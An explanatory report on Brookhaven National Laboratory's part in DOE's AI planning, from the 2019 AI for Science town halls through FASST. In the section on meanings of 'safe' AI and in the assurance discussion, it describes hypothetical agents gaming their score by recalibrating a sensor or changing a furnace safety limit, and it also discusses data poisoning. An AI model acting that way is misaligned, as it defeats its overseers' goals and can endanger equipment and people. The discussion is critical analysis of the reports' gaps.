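# Brookhaven National Laboratory in the Department of Energy's AI plans, from AI for Science to the Genesis Mission

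## Brookhaven and how the Department of Energy plans AI research

The US Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds energy research, and pays for much of the country's basic physics. It does much of this work through the 17 national laboratories it owns. One of them, Brookhaven National Laboratory, was founded in 1947 on Long Island, 60 miles east of midtown Manhattan. Since 2019, DOE and its laboratories have produced four plans for using artificial intelligence (AI) in science, energy and national security: the AI for Science town halls of 2019 and their 2020 report; a second report, in 2023; FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), a programme DOE proposed in 2024; and the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led federal programme that began in November 2025. Brookhaven produces enormous amounts of data but has no giant supercomputer,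 and this has a lot to do with its place in these plans.

### Who owns, runs and pays for Brookhaven

Each of the 17 laboratories answers to one office within DOE. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* lists ten under the Office of Science, which funds basic research. Three more (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The remaining four (Idaho, Savannah River, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies) report to other offices, and between them work on reactors, fossil fuels, renewable energy and environmental management. Brookhaven is one of the ten Office of Science laboratories, as are Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, whose scientists contributed heavily to the first of the four plans.

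DOE owns Brookhaven, but a contractor, Brookhaven Science Associates, has run it since 1998. The contractor is a partnership between nearby Stony Brook University and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation that manages or helps to manage six DOE laboratories. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Science Associates*, Battelle appoints five of the contractor's sixteen directors, the research foundation of the State University of New York appoints five for Stony Brook, and Columbia, Cornell, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Yale have one each. The management contract that took effect in January 2015 was worth $3.25 billion over five years, and good performance could extend it by up to 15 years, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Department of Energy, Brookhaven Science Associates Sign New Brookhaven Lab Management Contract*.

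DOE grades that performance every year. The Office of Science evaluates the contractors at its ten laboratories, and the results help set their fees and their chances of a contract extension, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The DOE Office of Science's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gave the laboratory an A− for its research and a B for the contractor's leadership. The contractor therefore has a financial reason to pursue DOE's current top priorities, which include AI.

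Brookhaven's budget was $884.3 million in fiscal 2024, by the laboratory's own figures, and the Office of Science is its main funder. In fiscal 2019, around the time of the town halls, the laboratory's operating costs were $587.5 million, according to *Brookhaven National Laboratory at a glance* (2021). The Office of Science's nuclear physics programme covered $200.3 million of this, its basic energy sciences programme $174.6 million, and its high-energy physics programme $74.8 million. NNSA paid $11.5 million. Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the Office of Science's computing programme, paid $2.3 million, about 0.4% of the total.

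That last figure surely understates how much computing Brookhaven did, because physics programmes often pay for the computers their experiments use. Still, when DOE's laboratories began to plan for AI, most of Brookhaven's income came from physics and materials research, and hardly any came from DOE's computing programme.

### Brookhaven's data

Much of that physics money went into user facilities, which are large instruments or computers that outside scientists can apply to use. Brookhaven has about 2,900 employees and hosted 7,214 facility users and visiting scientists in fiscal 2024.

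The biggest of these instruments was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Starting in 2000, it sent atomic nuclei in opposite directions around two rings, each 2.4 miles in circumference, and smashed them together at nearly the speed of light. Physicists used the debris to study quark-gluon plasma, a form of matter that last existed in nature about a microsecond after the Big Bang. RHIC made its final collisions on 6 February 2026. In that last run, the sPHENIX detector recorded more than 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of raw data, more than all earlier RHIC raw data combined, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026).

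Brookhaven keeps all this on magnetic tape, and a robot fetches the cartridge when a physicist requests a dataset. The same archive holds data from ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The archive passed 300 petabytes in 2024 and had doubled by early 2026. According to Brookhaven's slides on its operations, it holds 630 petabytes and is the largest store of nuclear and particle physics data in the United States.

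The National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), which opened in 2014, makes very bright X-rays that scientists use to look inside objects such as microchips and proteins. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Lighting the Way to Centralized Computing Support for Photon Science*, written when NSLS-II had 28 experimental stations running or starting up, forecast that it would eventually generate tens of petabytes of data a year. The speed of analysis matters as much as the volume of data, because results that take weeks come too late to help visiting scientists decide what to measure next. Brookhaven's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI models at the laboratory's imaging facilities have cut some analyses from weeks to minutes. At a third user facility, the Center for Functional Nanomaterials, scientists study materials with structures on the scale of billionths of a metre.

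RHIC's successor will be the Electron-Ion Collider, which reuses RHIC's tunnel and one of its two rings. It will cost about $2.8 billion and should begin scientific work by the mid 2030s, according to Physics Today's *A collider conversion* (2026). That leaves Brookhaven without a running collider for most of a decade, though it still has plenty of RHIC data to analyse. Accelerator physicists also plan to use RHIC's operating records to train AI algorithms that will tune the new collider.

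### Brookhaven's computing, and the supercomputers elsewhere

In October 2014 Brookhaven launched the Computational Science Initiative to bring together computing experts who had worked in separate programmes across the laboratory. The common term at the time was "big data", and the laboratory's announcement, *Brookhaven Lab Launches Computational Science Initiative* (2014), did not mention AI. The initiative was to develop tools for handling large datasets, run workshops and training in high-performance computing, and work with IBM and nearby universities. Its core was a new Center for Data-Driven Discovery, which would help the laboratory's scientific programmes share methods and recruit data scientists.

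New York State promised Brookhaven's Computational Science Initiative substantial funding over five years, in addition to money from the Office of Science and the laboratory itself, according to the laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Expands Computational Science Initiative*. Kerstin Kleese van Dam, who came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, became the initiative's director in 2015. Francis Alexander was later its deputy director. In *Computational Science at BNL*, a talk for visitors from ATLAS, Alexander described Brookhaven as a "Data Driven Science Laboratory", with high-energy physics as the largest source of the data.

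The initiative has since grown into the Computing and Data Sciences directorate. Nicholas D'Imperio, who joined Brookhaven in 2000 to write accelerator simulations, led the change as interim head from 2024 and became permanent head in August 2026. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Nicholas D'Imperio Named Associate Laboratory Director for Computing and Data Sciences*, the directorate then had 158 staff. That is around one in eighteen of the laboratory's employees. One of its three divisions does research in applied mathematics, AI and computational science. Another studies computer hardware, including chips that use less energy. The third runs the data centre, which began in 1997 as the computing facility for RHIC and ATLAS.

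Brookhaven does not have a leading supercomputer. The TOP500, the usual measure, ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year on a standard benchmark. LineShine, a Chinese computer, came first in November 2026, followed by El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The same three DOE machines led the list a year earlier, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

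Brookhaven was also missing from this group before the current machines arrived. *AI for Science*, a set of slides from April 2020 by Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, charts DOE's large computers from 2012 into the early 2020s. It shows machines at Oak Ridge, Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore, and others that Los Alamos and Sandia share, but none at Brookhaven. (Brookhaven's New York Blue, an IBM machine that D'Imperio helped to run, ranked fifth in the world in 2007.) Anyone at Brookhaven who wants to train a very large AI model therefore probably has to use another laboratory's computer, or a company's.

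### From workshop to award

A DOE research plan usually starts with a meeting. Scientists from the laboratories, universities and companies gather for a few days, split into groups by subject, and discuss what their field could do with better methods or bigger machines. The organisers, often laboratory staff, write a report on the discussions and present it to a committee of experts that advises the Office of Science on its research programmes. The slides by Stevens and colleagues summarised the town halls and the report for one such committee.

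Nothing up to this point commits anyone to spend money. The administration first has to include the idea in its annual budget request, and Congress has to approve the funds. A president can also direct departments through an executive order, but the order can't by itself give them new money. Once DOE has the money, it publishes a call for proposals. Teams of researchers apply, reviewers assess the applications, and DOE chooses which to fund.

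The step from report to budget is hard to trace. Officials read many reports, and the same few hundred people discuss the same ideas for years, so a programme that closely resembles an earlier report may be based entirely on it or not at all. A budget request or an order that cites the report is decent evidence of influence, and much stronger than a resemblance.

The path can also be very long. Stevens and colleagues modelled the 2019 town halls on a series of 2007 meetings about exascale computers, which do a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations a second. Their 2020 slides still listed the first exascale machines for 2021 to 2023, at least fourteen years after those meetings. The Genesis Mission moved much faster from launch to awards. In *Brookhaven National Lab awarded nearly $5M in federal funds for AI*, Ocasio (2026) counted 278 grants within about eight months of its launch.

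### Four degrees of participation

A laboratory can "take part" in a plan in at least four ways, and they are worth very different amounts.

A laboratory can contribute to a DOE research plan by sending people to the planning meeting, leading a session, or helping write the plan. The 2019 town halls had 1,309 registrations, and all 17 DOE laboratories took part, so attendance barely distinguishes Brookhaven from the others. Leading a session is a larger contribution because the leader steers the discussion and often drafts the summary, whose contents have a good chance of reaching the report. Writing the plan is a still larger contribution because authors decide what to keep and what to drop, although in a report with dozens of contributors most of them control only a few pages.

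A laboratory can also lead funded work, which means it receives an award and answers for the result. In September 2026, for example, Brookhaven announced that it would lead a $14 million project to build an AI model for planning the expansion of the electric grid (*Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, 2026). This is the most tangible of the four, but a laboratory doesn't have to do the other three first. It can win a large award under a plan it had no part in writing, and writing a good part of a plan doesn't guarantee it an award.

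Ocasio reported that Brookhaven leads seven Genesis Mission projects, with grants of $500,000 to $750,000 each, and contributes to 29 led by other organisations. Counting all 36 as Brookhaven's would make its role look about five times as large as counting only the seven it leads.

### What "safe" and "trustworthy" AI can mean

Some of the AI models in these plans are narrow. They learn from examples to do one job, such as picking rare events out of collider data. Others are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. People use the words "safe" and "trustworthy" about both kinds, and the words can mean at least three different things.

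One is a scientific model whose errors are known. Suppose an AI model at NSLS-II fills in missing parts of an X-ray image of a microchip, and the finished image shows a crack. The scientist needs to know how likely it is that the crack is really in the chip. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's prediction may be wrong. For instance, a model might give each measurement as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The scientist can check this by testing the model on a thousand cases with known answers and seeing whether about 900 of the answers fall inside their ranges.

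Such a check only shows that the ranges are reliable for cases like the thousand in the test. They may be worthless for a kind of particle collision that nobody has seen before, and finding such collisions is a large part of why physicists build colliders. Systematic effects are another difficulty. If a detector reads slightly high, every measurement is off in the same direction, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error. Stevens and colleagues asked for tools to quantify how such effects change the accuracy of complex models. They also listed "assurance" among the main challenges for AI research. The 2020 report uses the word to mean establishing whether an AI model is fit for its intended use and when people can trust it.

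"Safe" can also mean secure against theft and attack. A model may be accurate, with reliable error estimates, and still be easy to steal. If NNSA's scientists trained a model on restricted weapons data, a spy who copied the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) might be able to extract some of that data.

The third meaning concerns harm that an advanced AI system does through its own actions. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, might run a laboratory overnight in search of a stronger alloy. Its score comes from a strength sensor. If changing the sensor's calibration raises the score, the agent may do that and never find an alloy. This failure involves neither an intruder nor a badly estimated error. In a worse case, the agent might change a safety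 limit on a furnace.

This last example is close to what Brookhaven wants to build. According to the laboratory, its researchers are working on a "science exocortex", a group of AI agents that divide complex research tasks among themselves, and on laboratories that run experiments autonomously. The three kinds of safety overlap in this work. An agent that estimates its own uncertainty well is easier to supervise, and an intruder who alters a harmless agent's weights could make it dangerous. But a laboratory could spend years doing excellent work on error estimates for particle physics without studying whether an agent will do what people meant it to do.

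## The 2019 town halls and the AI for Science report

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to prioritize AI research. Between July and October of that year, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley held four two-day meetings, called town halls, on what DOE's scientists could do with AI over the next decade. A 16-chapter report followed in 2020. Fourteen people from Brookhaven registered for the town halls and four of them led discussions, but the report lists none of them as an author.

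### The four meetings

The first meeting took place at Argonne on 22 and 23 July, the second at Oak Ridge in August, the third at Berkeley in September, and the last in a Washington hotel on 22 and 23 October. The first three had much the same format. After some talks, people split into groups by scientific subject (materials, climate, biology, physics and so on) for a few hours. The next morning they split again by technical problem, such as statistics, data, software or computer hardware. Each group then had five or ten minutes to report to everyone else.

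The slides by Stevens and colleagues break down the 1,309 registrations into 357 for Argonne, 330 for Oak Ridge, 349 for Berkeley and 273 for Washington. The total excludes another 100 people who followed the Berkeley meeting online. It counts people once for each meeting they registered for, and some went to several. Argonne's Stefan Wild, for example, co-led sessions at all four. The number of people was therefore lower, though still above 1,000.

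### What the report proposed

Nine of the 16 chapters cover uses of AI, from chemistry to the electric grid, and the other seven cover the research and equipment that AI would need. Stevens and colleagues used "AI" broadly, to include statistics and automated control as well as machine learning. They expected AI models to stand in for slow simulations, pick rare events out of detector data, and run "self-driving" laboratories that choose their own experiments. In one example, machine learning cuts the time to discover a new class of battery materials from 14 years to less than five. The report came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and chapter 10 lists software that could pass eighth-grade science exams among recent advances.

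The report isn't a detailed plan for carrying any of this out, but its introduction suggests two lines of work with industry. One would put AI close to DOE's instruments, with common tools for designing, steering and operating them. The other would adapt DOE's supercomputers and data systems to AI. The work on instruments was the better fit for Brookhaven, with its colliding nuclei and X-rays. It also called for hardware that companies had little reason to build. A self-driving car needs an answer within milliseconds, but some light sources and electron microscopes need one within about 100 nanoseconds, which is 10,000 times faster. (The report gives the factor as over 100,000, apparently a slip.)

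### Brookhaven's part

Brookhaven had 14 registrants, about as many as Fermilab or Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Sandia, which like Brookhaven didn't host a meeting, had more than 50. Ten of the 14 Brookhaven registrants appear only as names on the list, which shows only that they signed up. They are Anthony DeGennaro, Thomas Flynn, Shantenu Jha, Meifeng Lin, Yuewei Lin, Gilchan Park, Ji Hwan Park, Line Pouchard, Yihui Ren and Carlos Soto.

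The other four each co-led a session with someone from the host laboratory, on subjects close to Brookhaven's strengths. At Argonne, which held 17 sessions, Shinjae Yoo co-led one of two on imaging and user facilities, Kerstin Kleese van Dam co-led the one on data infrastructure, and Francis Alexander co-led one of two on combining simulation with data. At Oak Ridge, which also held 17 sessions, Torre Wenaus was one of three leaders of the session on fundamental physics. No one from Brookhaven led a session at Berkeley or Washington.

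The Washington town hall probably mattered most for the report. Its 15 sessions match 15 of the 16 chapters, all except fusion, and it closed with a working lunch to coordinate the writing. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley supplied all the leaders of those sessions, the three chairs of the town halls, and 79 of the 85 people whom Stevens and colleagues credit with significant contributions to the final text. The other six came from Pacific Northwest, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, the company General Atomics and two universities.

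Some of what Brookhaven's participants said may have reached the report through the scientists who led sessions with Yoo, Kleese van Dam and Wenaus, all of whom were on the writing team. But the appendices don't show whose ideas were used. The introduction's examples of X-ray sources are the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne and the Advanced Light Source at Berkeley, not Brookhaven's NSLS-II. Both of those machines were due for upgrades, so the choice may have nothing to do with who wrote the report. The evidence here supports two of the four ways a laboratory can take part in a plan: Brookhaven sent people, and they led sessions.

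### Two smaller meetings

Brookhaven had a larger share in two DOE roundtables that year. On 5 June, before the first town hall, the Office of Science held a one-day meeting on data for AI with specialists from 12 laboratories. Yoo was one of six people, each from a different laboratory, who wrote the report. *Data and Models* (Fagnan, Nashed et al., 2019) found that much of DOE's scientific data was poorly suited to AI. Researchers struggled to find it, move it, or tell from its labels what it contained. The six recommended publishing benchmark datasets on which AI developers could compare their methods, because ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, had arguably set off the deep learning boom.

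Fagnan and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on classified data is itself classified, an important question for a department with nuclear weapons. Nobody knew how much of the data an outsider could recover from such a model, so the laboratories shared these models no more widely than the data itself. The same report includes "human oversight" as a heading in its list of obstacles. This oversight was mostly people patching together incompatible software and finding somewhere to store the data, and had little to do with checking an AI model's decisions.

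The second roundtable, on AI at X-ray, neutron and nanoscience facilities, met in Bethesda, just outside Washington, on the same two days as the Washington town hall. Four of its 25 participants (not counting the two chairs) came from Brookhaven: Alexander, Dean Hidas, Stuart Wilkins and Kevin Yager. Alexander is very unlikely to have participated fully in both meetings.

The resulting report, the Department of Energy's *Producing and Managing Large Scientific Data with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, sets out four research priorities, including autonomous control of instruments. An illustration shows an autonomous workflow that Brookhaven was developing at the Complex Materials Scattering beamline, one of the experimental stations around NSLS-II's X-ray source. The participants' motto for validation was "trust but verify". They wanted standards that would convince visiting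 scientists that an AI method was accurate and didn't bias their results.

### Assurance

The town hall report goes further into what such standards would have to cover. In chapter 10, on the foundations of AI, Stevens and colleagues name assurance as one of three grand challenges. The other two are building scientific knowledge into AI models and making them learn efficiently. Assurance covers a model's construction, training and deployment, and it includes:

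- validity, which requires that the model make the right decision for the right reason;
- robustness to errors in the input and to rare cases that the training data may lack;
- reproducibility;
- uncertainty quantification, for the model itself and for the way people use it;
- explainability and interpretability, so that people can understand what the model does;
- training data with enough information in it, and without biases or accidental patterns that would spoil the model's decisions;
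- resistance to attack by someone who wants the model to fail;
- proof, where possible, that a model can learn the task at all from the data available.

According to the chapter, little of this existed. Changes to an image too small for people to see could make a model misclassify it. Some of the best-founded methods for estimating uncertainty, such as Bayesian neural networks, needed too much computing for many problems. People were adopting AI much faster than they were learning why it succeeded or failed.

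At a beamline like the one at NSLS-II, for example, a scientist might study a plastic film whose recipe changes gradually from one end to the other, to find which recipe gives the most orderly arrangement of molecules. X-rays scatter off orderly material into sharp peaks and off disorderly material into a blur. Measuring every point on the film would take a week, but the scientist has one night, so an AI model uses each measurement to select the next point.

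If the ordering depends mainly on the humidity on the day someone made the film, and nobody recorded the humidity, more old data of the same kind won't help a model learn this task.

A model can also learn accidental patterns. Perhaps most of the orderly films in the archive were also thick, and thick films scatter more X-rays. The model may then have learned to score films by brightness, and it will still do well on any test that uses films from the same archive. The remedy in chapter 10 is to design an experiment that shows whether the score depends on order or brightness, in this case by making a thick, disorderly film and checking whether it scores highly. Researchers can also use explainability to catch the mistake, by trying to match the numbers inside the model to quantities that physicists already use, such as the width of a peak. If the score follows total brightness but not peak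 width, the model is using the wrong pattern.

The model also has to estimate how accurate its predictions are at points it hasn't measured. Errors come from detector noise, the small number of measurements, and assumptions built into the model. If it assumes that order changes smoothly along the film, it may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction for a narrow strip where the plastic suddenly crystallises. To test robustness, the scientist could dim the beam, switch off part of the detector, or feed in readings that an attacker had altered. To test reproducibility, the scientist could start the model at the other end of the film and see whether it arrives at the same recipe.

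How good a model's answers need to be depends on how they are used. If the model chooses a bad point to measure next, a few minutes are wasted, but the measurements are still real. If the same model decides which recipe goes into the published paper, the scientist should hold it to a much higher standard.

A model could pass all these tests and still fail if its goal is wrong. Suppose it is told to find the sharpest peaks. The film sits on a wafer of silicon, a nearly perfect crystal whose peaks are sharper than those of any plastic. If the film has a scratch, the model may spend the night measuring the bare silicon. It would still pass the tests, because its readings would be accurate, its confidence would be justified, and a second run would return to the same scratch.

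Such a model seems to fail assurance by definition, because it doesn't suit its intended use, but nothing in chapter 10 would prompt anyone to look for the problem. The chapter discusses reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to earn a reward. It says that designing rewards may make training slow and expensive, but doesn't mention that a model could earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. Artificial general intelligence comes up once, as a possible ultimate goal of AI research, in a paragraph on explainability.

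The report therefore deals mainly with safety, in the sense of scientific models whose errors are known. It partly covers security. Stevens and colleagues discuss attacks on models and access to sensitive data, and Berkeley hosted a session on cybersecurity and privacy. Alignment is missing from the introduction and the chapters on foundations, software and facilities, where one would most expect it. Chapter 11 comes closest, with a request for a way to write constraints, such as safeguards, into the instructions for automated workflows.

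### Facilities without a human in the loop

That omission matters more given chapter 16, on connecting DOE's facilities. Stevens and colleagues describe an AI "orchestrator" that would send data and computing jobs among the laboratories based on available hardware, energy costs and the urgency of the work. They hoped that within ten years scientists could have AI-driven experiments whose data and computing went wherever they were needed "without a human in the loop".

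Taken literally, this wish is fairly modest, because it concerns the routing of data and computing jobs. Software already does this in many places, and a wrong decision would usually mean a delay. But the chapter also describes future self-driving experimental facilities, and chapter 11 describes experiments that run with no scientist on site. There, the machine would make the kind of decision that the beamline example shows to be difficult.

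Chapter 10 treats assurance as an unsolved problem, but chapter 16 sets a ten-year goal without making it conditional on a solution, probably because different teams wrote the two chapters. The introduction comes closer to connecting them by treating verifiable trust as being as important as capabilities for AI that controls critical services. It doesn't say how much trust would be enough or who would decide.

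### The advisory committee and what followed

The Office of Science also asked its advisory committee on computing what to do about AI. The committee appointed a subcommittee, whose chair came from the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, according to DOE's catalogue entry for *Opportunities and Challenges from Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. In its final draft (Department of Energy, 2020), the subcommittee recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative with funding on the same scale as DOE's exascale computing programme. The initiative would have four closely linked parts: applications, algorithms and foundations, software, and new hardware. It would begin with research, which would continue through the later development and deployment.

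The town halls' influence is fairly easy to trace here. The subcommittee cited the town hall report, and the four parts of its proposed initiative are almost identical to the four areas Stevens and colleagues list at the end of their introduction. The town halls weren't the only source, since the subcommittee also credited the president's council of science advisers with recommending such an initiative. The subcommittee also kept much of the town hall report's material on assurance. It wanted AI methods for science to be provably correct, expose biases and quantify their errors.

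The recommendation came with no money. DOE's catalogue lists a successor to the report by Stevens and colleagues, but it is another report, from 2023, on a new round of workshops in summer 2022. In 2024 DOE was still proposing a large AI programme, FASST, so the initiative had evidently not come about on the scale the subcommittee wanted.

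## The 2023 report and the FASST proposal

DOE's laboratories held another round of AI workshops in the summer of 2022, less than three years after the last town hall. Eleven people from Brookhaven registered, but the 2023 report on the workshops lists none of them as contributors. In 2024 DOE proposed FASST, a programme that would have cost $2.4 billion a year, but Congress never passed the bill to authorise it.

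### Why a second report came so soon

*Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for returning to the subject. One was that AI had changed since the 2020 report, when many of the methods it described were at an early stage or their abilities at a larger scale were still unknown. Companies had since trained language models large enough to take on new tasks after seeing only a few examples. ChatGPT grew to 100 million users during the months it took to compile the 2023 report.

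The other reason was how DOE organised its work. In 2019 it had seemed enough to let each field take up AI at its own pace. Carter and colleagues now thought this would bring only incremental gains while other countries invested in much bigger programmes. They wanted focused campaigns of hundreds of people each, on the scale of DOE's exascale computing project.

The Office of Science and NNSA jointly guided the workshops, and six laboratories each had one member on the programme committee. This time NNSA's laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, joined Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, so the report has a chapter on nuclear weapons. The chapter's boldest goal is to produce the first unit of a weapon faster, which now takes more than a decade.

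The three workshops took place at Tennessee State University, the University of California, Davis, and Bowie State University in Maryland. Argonne National Laboratory's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI* puts attendance at over 1,000, but the report itself lists only about 400 registrants. The larger figure seems to be the combined attendance of the 2019 and 2022 meetings.

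### Brookhaven's eleven registrants

Seven of the eleven had also registered for the town halls: Francis Alexander, Shantenu Jha, Kerstin Kleese van Dam, Line Pouchard, Yihui Ren, Carlos Soto and Shinjae Yoo. The other four were Matthew Carbone, Vanessa López-Marrero, Hubertus van Dam and Lav Varshney.

Jha and a co-chair from Livermore led one of the 20 sessions at Bowie State, on workflows for automated discovery, the software that coordinates data and computing between instruments and computer centres. Chapter 13 covers the same subject and may include some of what the session discussed. The agendas for the other two workshops don't name session leaders, so other people from Brookhaven may have led sessions there.

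None of the report's 39 key contributors came from Brookhaven, while Argonne, Berkeley, Livermore and Oak Ridge had seven each. Brookhaven appears on page 143 as one of six partners in CANDLE, a project that applied deep learning to cancer research. CANDLE's five leaders came from the other five partners.

### Six approaches

The 2020 report went mostly field by field. Carter and colleagues started instead from six ways of using AI, each of which could serve many fields:

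- surrogate models, which imitate slow simulations;
- foundation models for scientific knowledge;
- property inference and inverse design, which predict how a material will behave or search for one that behaves as required;
- design, prediction and control of complex systems, such as accelerators and power grids;
- robotic laboratories that choose and run their own experiments;
- AI that writes and improves software.

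Surrogate models address the steep rise in computing power that simulations need as they become more detailed. Making a three-dimensional physics simulation ten times finer requires ten times as many points in each direction, or 1,000 times as many in total, and usually ten times as many time steps. The simulation therefore needs about 10,000 times as much computing power.

To build a surrogate, researchers run the full simulation a limited number of times with different inputs, train an AI model to predict the outputs from the inputs, and then use the model for cases nobody has simulated. Carter and colleagues described an example from fusion energy, a surrogate for a simulation of hot plasma that ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original. At that rate, a week-long calculation takes two minutes. Speed matters because plasma in a reactor can become unstable very quickly, and a control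 system can prevent this only if it receives the prediction in time to act.

The simplest surrogates know nothing about physics. They tend to be inaccurate outside the range of their training data, and they may break basic laws, for instance by predicting that energy appears from nowhere. One remedy is to penalise the model during training for two kinds of error:

L = L<sub>data</sub> + λL<sub>physics</sub>

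Here L<sub>data</sub> measures how far the predictions are from known results, L<sub>physics</sub> measures how badly they violate the equations of physics, and λ sets the balance between the two. This helps, but according to chapter 1 the training takes a lot of computation and the results are less reliably accurate than those of classical methods. A surrogate also inherits any mistakes in the simulation it learned from. And it saves time only after a lot of initial computation, since one for DOE's biggest simulations may need tens to hundreds of full runs as training data.

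Foundation models were the largest change from 2020. Carter and colleagues hoped to train one for each of several fields on DOE's experimental data, simulations, code and papers, to produce a digital equivalent of a human expert. They expected first versions within ten years and use throughout the laboratories within 20. But a language model learns by predicting missing words, and nobody knew what the corresponding training task should be for data such as a simulation of flowing liquid. They also described the models' ability to learn new scientific tasks from a few examples as unproven (p. 32).

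### Trust and alignment

Most of the material on trust is in chapter 12 (pages 112 to 116). It covers much the same topics as "assurance" did in the 2020 report, but focuses more on the person who has to act on the model's output. Carter and colleagues ask for evidence that would convince this person, which may be quite different from what convinces a statistician (page 113). They also warn that a certificate without sound mathematics behind it is worse than no certificate, because people will rely on it (page 114).

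A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train or run many versions of a model and see how much they disagree. In Chapter 17, Carter and colleagues suggest that this could come to use more computing than anything else in AI modelling (p. 144). The estimate also has to arrive before the decision it is meant to inform, or it is useless to someone like a power grid operator, however good it is.

The chapters on foundation models, mathematics and ethics don't cover alignment. Carter and colleagues come closest on page 114, where they write that in autonomous discovery it is hard to define the task and the "cost function", the score the system is meant to minimise. They treat this mainly as an obstacle to learning. Like the 2020 report, theirs doesn't discuss systems that score well in a way nobody wanted.

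This gap is more serious than it was in 2020 because chapter 12 also calls for AI to become "more self-guided". Users would state an abstract goal, and the system would choose its own data, methods and models. They would therefore rely more on the system understanding what they meant. Carter and colleagues ask for physical limits on what such systems can do, which would prevent some accidents whatever the goal. They also cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that treats alignment as one of four main problems, but only in connection with uncertainty and explanations.

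### Security, misuse and jobs

Carter and colleagues worried about data poisoning, in which someone adds false examples to the training data to corrupt the model (pages 6 and 114). Foundation models make this worse because a flaw in one model can reach every team that adapts it.

The 2023 report discusses misuse only briefly. On page 32, it warns that foundation models for biomedicine and security could spread harm and "pose a national threat", and it proposes that developers build them only jointly with government agencies. That might control who uses DOE's own models, but it does nothing about models that companies or other governments build. The same passage says DOE's models could help counter the danger of AI-engineered pathogens.

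None of the 2020 report's chapters was about ethics or employment. Chapter 16 of the new one covers both, on pages 138 to 141. Carter and colleagues expected automation to affect entry-level jobs most, and page 6 says that many of today's entry-level research functions may disappear. This creates a problem for training, since junior scientists learn partly by doing the routine work that AI would take over. The chapter recommends new training for early-career staff, though most of it is about recruiting a more diverse workforce. (Women made up 20% of DOE's technical research staff.)

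The chapter's discussion of ethics draws on a series of discussions that took place between December 2021 and February 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report*. Participants asked for a framework within DOE to advise on ethical questions in AI research. The framework was still a recommendation in 2023, and Carter and colleagues thought the arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals had made it more urgent.

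### What FASST would have done

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required DOE to work with companies and universities on building foundation models for science, energy and security, and to develop tests for whether AI models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order also required a public report on what AI could do for the electric grid, which DOE published in April 2024 as *AI for Energy*.

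Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), he asked his audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". In *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, Stevens (2024) presented the programme as a continuation of the 2019 and 2022 workshops. He had helped lead both, so he had a stake in this account, but the proposal's content makes it believable.

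DOE published a roadmap on 16 July. MeriTalk listed its four parts: data in a form AI can use; very large computers for AI; "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI models and systems"; and applications. The subtitle of DOE's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also includes the words "safe" and "trustworthy".

The Department of Energy AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

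*FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a set of slides by the head of a Brookhaven computing department, divides the annual sum into $1 billion, $700 million, $500 million and $200 million for the four parts. Safety work had no separate sum and was in the same part as model building, so it would have had to compete with model building for money. In Hoisie's version of the chart, this part is called "Foundation Models for Science, Security, and Energy", which no longer includes the word "safe". "Responsible AI Techniques" still appears as a label in another diagram.

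In autumn 2024 DOE asked the public how the department and its laboratories could provide "a national AI capability for the public interest", with replies due by 11 November. Donald Trump won the presidential election six days before the deadline. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and FASST apparently never had a budget of its own.

### Should DOE build and test frontier models?

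Carter and colleagues argued that DOE should build AI because companies wouldn't do this work. They pointed out that a model that helps run a power grid needs error estimates and explanations, unlike an app that recognises faces in holiday photographs. DOE also had unusual data, secure computers, and experience of running a project with more than 1,000 people. They expected that by late 2023 DOE's Frontier and Aurora supercomputers would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system on which OpenAI trained GPT-4.

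That comparison makes DOE look somewhat better equipped than it is, because scientists in many fields share those two machines, whereas a company can devote a whole system to one model for months. Carter and colleagues wanted at least several more exascale computers.

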